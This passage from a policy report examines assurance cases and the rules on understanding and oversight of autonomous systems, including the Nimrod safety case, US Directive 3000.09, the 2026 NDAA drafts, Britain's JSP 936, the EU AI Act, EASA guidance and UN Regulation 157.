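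Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far built only the part that works before deployment, which automatically rewrites sections of the argument when certain mathematical checks on the robot's design change. They have planned the monitoring and update stages but not yet built them. Zheng and colleagues say that combining different kinds of evidence and certifying a system throughout its life are among the research challenges for vehicles that use large AI models.

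The army could do a simpler version by hand. For the claim about wrong turns, it might monitor the following:

| What to monitor | Observation that withdraws the claim | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite signal near forks | Signal lost for more than five seconds | The truck stops until the operator confirms its position |
| Operators' rosters | One operator has two trucks | The second truck waits |
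| Simulator sessions with 20 planted wrong turns | Four or more missed | Operators approve every turn until they have retrained |
| Software versions | Any change to the planner or the display | Testers repeat the affected trials first |

One observation is enough to withdraw the claim if it contradicts an assumption. The case assumes one truck per operator, so it does not cover a shift whose roster gives an operator two. The threshold for missed turns is harder to choose, because the claim allows operators to miss up to 5%. At exactly that rate, they would miss at least one turn in 64% of sessions, so withdrawing the claim after a single miss would often mean withdrawing it while operators were still meeting it. They would miss four or more in only 1.6% of sessions. But if their true miss rate doubled to 10%, they would still miss four or more in only 13% of sessions. Combining results over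 several months would make such an increase easier to detect.

The truck's own logs could also be misleading. A month with no reported wrong turns might mean that the truck made none, or that nobody noticed them. So somebody has to compare a sample of trips with the correct routes afterwards, including trips on which the operator did nothing.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The fleet's safety case had been finished eighteen months earlier, after nearly four years of work that cost more than £400,000.

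*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, found that a widespread assumption had undermined the work (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books). People thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they were writing an argument for a conclusion they had already accepted.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, told nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case entirely to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base took part, and very few people there knew the case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session when 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system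 in a bay where fuel ran close to pipes at 400 degrees.

The Nimrod's history should have raised doubts. The aircraft had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to regard leaks as normal. Thirty years of flying was evidence of safety, but by the 2000s the aircraft were older and flying more demanding missions, so that record was a weaker guide to future safety.

Although this safety case gave people a false sense of security, Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and recommended keeping them with changes. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short and easy to understand, and the people who operate and maintain the equipment to have a major role in writing them.

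The last recommendation would be useful for the truck, because a driver who has used the quarry track for years probably knows that satellite navigation fails there, while an outside consultant working from the receiver's certificate probably doesn't.

### One-sided evidence

The new name alone won't stop authors from looking mainly for evidence that supports their claims. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite this bias because their purpose is to show that a system is safe. She wants engineers to try to show that it is unsafe. Goal Structuring Notation can add to the problem, because authors usually put the desired conclusion in the top box before anybody has examined the evidence. Haddon-Cave has seen diagrams yards long, and warns that complexity can give false comfort.

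Recording doubts is meant to counter this bias, but it works only if somebody looks hard for them, and a developer with a contract to win has little reason to. A separate reviewer with access to the truck and its operators could look instead. Officials could judge the review partly by what it found, and they should probably be suspicious if the case for a complicated machine lists no open doubts.

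### Can anybody put a number on confidence?

Officials want to know how sure they can be of the main claim. Suppose reviewers are 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims about the wrong turn. The chance that all five are true is 77% (0.95⁵) if the sub-claims could fail independently, 95% if one shared mistake would make them all false together, and 75% if no two could be false at once. Nobody knows which of these is closest, and the original 95% was also a judgement.

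Researchers have proposed many calculations that are more elaborate. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed them and showed that they could give implausible results. Advocates of the calculations had mostly supported them with worked examples instead of experiments or studies of past cases.

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider whether the argument is logically sound, how probable its claims are, how well it survives deliberate challenge and what risks remain, rather than relying on a single number. They aim for confidence so firm that no credible new information would change the decision. That is a very high standard for the detector on an autonomous truck, and an official may have to accept less confidence and restrict the truck's use accordingly.

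### Do assurance cases improve decisions?

Few researchers have tested whether assurance cases lead officials to approve fewer dangerous machines. Tate notes that international standards bodies have adopted assurance cases as their preferred approach, which is evidence that experts find them useful but not that they have this effect. The Nimrod case shows how badly an assurance case can fail, but not how often others succeed, because there is no inquiry when an aircraft flies safely.

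An experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give two groups of officials the same evidence about a truck, one as an assurance case and the other as ordinary test reports, and plant several flaws in it, such as a receiver accredited only for use under open sky. They could count how many flaws each group found and how many officials approved the truck anyway. A third group could receive the assurance case with the doubts removed, to show whether a tidy argument makes officials less careful.

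## What do current rules require beyond testing?

The rules that apply to an autonomous system largely determine whether anyone writes an assurance case for it or checks that its operators understand it. Nearly all the main rules require testing. They differ more on what an operator should be able to see, explain and predict.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, so it doesn't cover the supply truck unless the army fits a weapon to it.

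Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Besides test results, the officials have to verify before fielding that:

- trained operators can readily understand the interface, which must show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off
- operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them to understand what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions
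- somebody is monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the data or the way people use the weapon that could cause failures.

The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained, and designers must use technology that is "explainable by relevant personnel". The directive's definition of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. As written, the directive therefore covers gaps in operators' understanding of a system as well as gaps in testers' understanding.

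The directive also requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. After smaller changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work. But the directive calls for weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly, and frequent updates can make what operators have learned outdated. The services must review training periodically, but the directive does not specifically require anyone to tell operators which situations a new version handles worse.

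One exemption from the senior review covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles by targeting objects rather than people, when attacks leave little time to respond or could overwhelm the defences. Patriot's defence against missiles would probably qualify, although its worst mistakes in 2003 came from misidentifying crewed aircraft as missiles. The requirements for testing, interfaces and training would still apply.

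### Undefined terms

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define that phrase or "explainable".

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who writes that the phrase requires broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. A person could assess an area, decide to deploy the weapon there, and then let it operate autonomously. That decision would be well informed only if the person could predict what the weapon would do there.

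The directive's phrase "explainable by relevant personnel" could mean that an engineer can explain the weapon's decisions after an accident, or that its operator can explain them during a mission. A heat map might be enough for the engineer but useless to the operator. The directive also doesn't require anyone to check that an explanation accurately reflects how the weapon made its decision.

The directive also sets no pass mark for "readily understandable", so it gives officials no way to settle disagreements over a test result. If 18 of 20 trained operators shown the interface correctly predict what the weapon will do next, one official could call that a success. Another could point out that, with 95% confidence, as many as 28% of all operators might get it wrong.

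Vague wording lets one directive cover both a loitering drone and a ship's gun, when no single number would suit both. Officials could still set a number for each weapon, such as the share of planted failures that operators must catch. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### The rewrite and the defence bill

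On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The same week, Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported the president's wider instruction to adopt AI faster. The January 2023 text was still the published version in December.

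Congress has been moving towards more detailed rules. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Liang reports that the draft would put the directive's review process into law and require autonomous weapons to have:

- supervision by human operators, who can intervene or end an engagement
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
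- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The monitoring data would help operators during a mission, while the records would mainly help investigators afterwards. Like the truck's log, the records may contain a neural network's scores but not the reason for them.

The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would let instructors pool reports of rare failures, but only if units report honestly and somebody turns the reports into training.

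Another provision would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the skills soldiers need, which might reveal whether operators are losing the ability to take over. The committee also endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to restrain autonomy in general.

The Office of Senator Kelly (2026) highlights the draft's legal requirement for "ultimate human responsibility". This would clarify who is accountable, but an operator can be responsible for a shot they had no way to predict.

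The House committee's version was shorter. It required the Pentagon to update its own policy, considering many of the same issues, and left more detail to the department. An earlier House draft also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to a summary by the House Armed Services Committee.

Negotiators have since worked on a common text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. Each chamber published a version that day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that some differences remained. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on a repository for test and evaluation, an alternative testing pathway for some programmes, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. The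 Senate committee's June framework will bind the Pentagon only if Congress passes, and the president signs, a bill that contains it.

Basumallik and colleagues list three duties to inform Congress that earlier defence bills already place on the Pentagon. It must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so the rewrite will trigger a briefing. It must report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. It must also notify the committees within 30 days of waiving the directive, giving the reason and the waiver's expected duration.

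### Who would do the testing?

The Pentagon's budget request for the coming year would cut funding for its operational test office, DOT&E, by two thirds. The office approves test plans for major weapons, judges whether testing was rigorous enough, and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. The Senate committee's draft would also make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt.

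Shrinking the office would not remove any duty from the directive, and the armed services would still run the trials. But fewer people would be available to check those trials independently. They could review each weapon less thoroughly or take longer, though the delay would defeat the purpose if the aim is speed. Evidence about operators would probably weaken early, because measuring how often they miss planted failures takes many trials.

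### Britain's rules for AI in defence

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It is departmental policy rather than law. It covers AI across defence, including unarmed machines, so a British version of the supply truck would have to comply with it.

JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One of them, "understanding", requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in mechanisms to make this possible. Under the 2022 policy, what a person needs to understand depends on their role. It may include what the system is for, where it should not be used, how well it performs and how it may fail. This is close to what an operator needs to understand to predict failures.

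The policy also allows for machine-learning systems that are difficult to explain fully. It requires that people can audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy whoever is accountable. This is more realistic than demanding a complete explanation, but an audit after the event doesn't help an operator who has to decide at the time.

Each defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, so there is a named person to ask whether operators understand a system. But "appropriately" is as vague as the American "appropriate", and the policy sets no common test of whether somebody understands enough. British forces already need a safety case for their equipment, where they can record the evidence. Directive 3000.09 does not require one, although the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook recommends assurance arguments.

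### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as safety software that manages road traffic.

Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it properly. The instructions must state how accurate a system is and which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous, which is information on resolution that a simple certificate leaves out. For example, a traffic controller might read that the software miscounts vehicles in heavy snow.

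Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias* (over-reliance). Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

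The Act is unusual in naming over-reliance as a risk, but the 2008 experiment with fault-diagnosis software suggested that awareness alone may do little to reduce it. An organisation could show its staff a slide about automation bias and claim to have complied. Practice with planted failures would be better evidence that staff can oversee the system.

These articles don't apply directly to cars and aircraft. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under existing vehicle and aviation laws. The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. In 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as traffic management, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate.

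### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written some of the most detailed guidance on explanation. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates the explanations that pilots and controllers need during operations from those that developers and accident investigators need afterwards. An explanation for a pilot should be clear, relevant to the task, at the right level of detail, and available in time to act on.

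By these criteria, even a faithful explanation fails if the controller has no time to read it. American and British policies distinguish less clearly between explanations for operators and explanations for investigators.

EASA also distinguishes two kinds of human-AI teaming. In *cooperation*, the software carries out agreed tasks to help a person reach their own goal. In *collaboration*, the person and the software work on a shared goal and may divide the tasks differently as events develop. Collaboration requires more from the display, because a controller who doesn't know which tasks the software has taken over may repeat a task or wrongly assume that it has been done.

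The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications based on this work, starting with systems that assist people or team up with them. A display could meet every criterion for a good explanation and still lead pilots to accept more bad advice, as some explanations did in experiments, so manufacturers would also need to measure pilots' decisions.

### Road vehicles

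UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, by contrast requires very little understanding from drivers. It covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. The car must check that the driver is available and signal clearly when the driver has to take over. If the driver doesn't respond within about ten seconds, the car must start bringing itself safely to a stop. The regulation first limited such cars to 60 km/h, and a later amendment allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes.

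This is close to runtime assurance, because safety doesn't depend on the driver knowing why the car has requested a takeover. Safety still depends on the takeover itself, because drivers need time to stabilise the steering after they take control.

The car must also record when the system was on, when it signalled the driver to take over, and when it made an emergency manoeuvre. These records help investigators establish whether the driver or the system was in control. They don't show how the software classified what its sensors detected, the information investigators most needed after the Tempe crash.

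In January 2026, a UN working party completed draft rules for automated driving in general, for a vote by the full vehicle forum in June. The draft requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, write a safety case and report on how their vehicles perform in service. Like UL 4600, it treats testing as one source of evidence for a larger argument. The draft has two parallel texts because the United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles and doesn't apply UN regulations such as 157.

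All these documents ask for some form of testing and a usable interface. They differ more in their other requirements:

| Rule | Explanation | Operator training | Written safety argument | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "Relevant personnel" can explain the technology | Services certify it | No | Yes |
| Britain's JSP 936 | People understand enough for their role | Yes | Yes, under general defence safety rules | Yes |
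| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Users can interpret the output | Overseers must be trained | Risk and technical files, but no assurance case | Yes |
| EASA guidance | Clear, relevant and in time | Yes | Safety assessment | Yes |
| UN Regulation 157 | No | No | Documented safety concept | Yes |

None of these rules requires a manufacturer to show that operators' trust is calibrated. A developer could satisfy most of them with a well-designed screen, a training course and a monitoring plan, without counting how often operators accept the machine's mistakes.

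### Do the duties slow useful weapons?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon in January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The case for speed is clearest with cheap attack drones, which change faster than a normal weapons programme. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a later memo that is meant to shorten the approval of weapons that shoot drones down.

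Delaying a defensive weapon for more testing can kill people. Suppose ten drones attack a base each month, existing defences stop seven, and a new autonomous gun would stop nine. Three more months of testing would let six more drones through. If that testing has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise bring down a friendly aircraft, the delay is worthwhile only if losing the aircraft is worse than 60 drone hits (6 ÷ 0.1). A commander facing these attacks might reasonably want the gun without the extra testing.

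The directive already allows for this in part by exempting many defensive systems from senior review and letting the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Its definition of failure also includes the caveat that minimising risk doesn't mean never engaging targets. A critic who thinks the directive itself is too slow would need to show how much of a typical delay comes from its reviews rather than from contracts, funding or ordinary engineering. The new notices to Congress should at least reveal how often the Pentagon uses the waiver.

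Critics worry that without firm duties, human judgement will exist only in name. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) calls for robust safeguards in the defence bill, and Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argue that the proposals in Congress still leave important gaps in civilian protection. The Tornado shootdown supports their concern. The Patriot crew had learned not to question the system, but the shot would still have complied with a rule that required only human approval.

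Binding requirements can also be met only on paper. A service can certify that an operator finished a course without knowing whether they would spot a false track. More paperwork of this kind would take time and protect nobody, so both sides have reason to prefer testing directly what operators do when the system is wrong.

Such a test need not add much delay, because crews can practise with deliberately introduced faults while engineers are still testing the weapon. The Pentagon is also reorganising how it trains people for this work. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that set a deadline of 4 December for directing the services on career fields in robotics, and called for a new autonomous warfare command to begin operating by October 2027. Specialists could learn a machine's weaknesses in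 more depth than soldiers who use it occasionally.

Patriot also shows the risk of leaving operator preparation until later. The Army cut Patriot crews' training, then effectively lost the use of the system after the F-18 shootdown.
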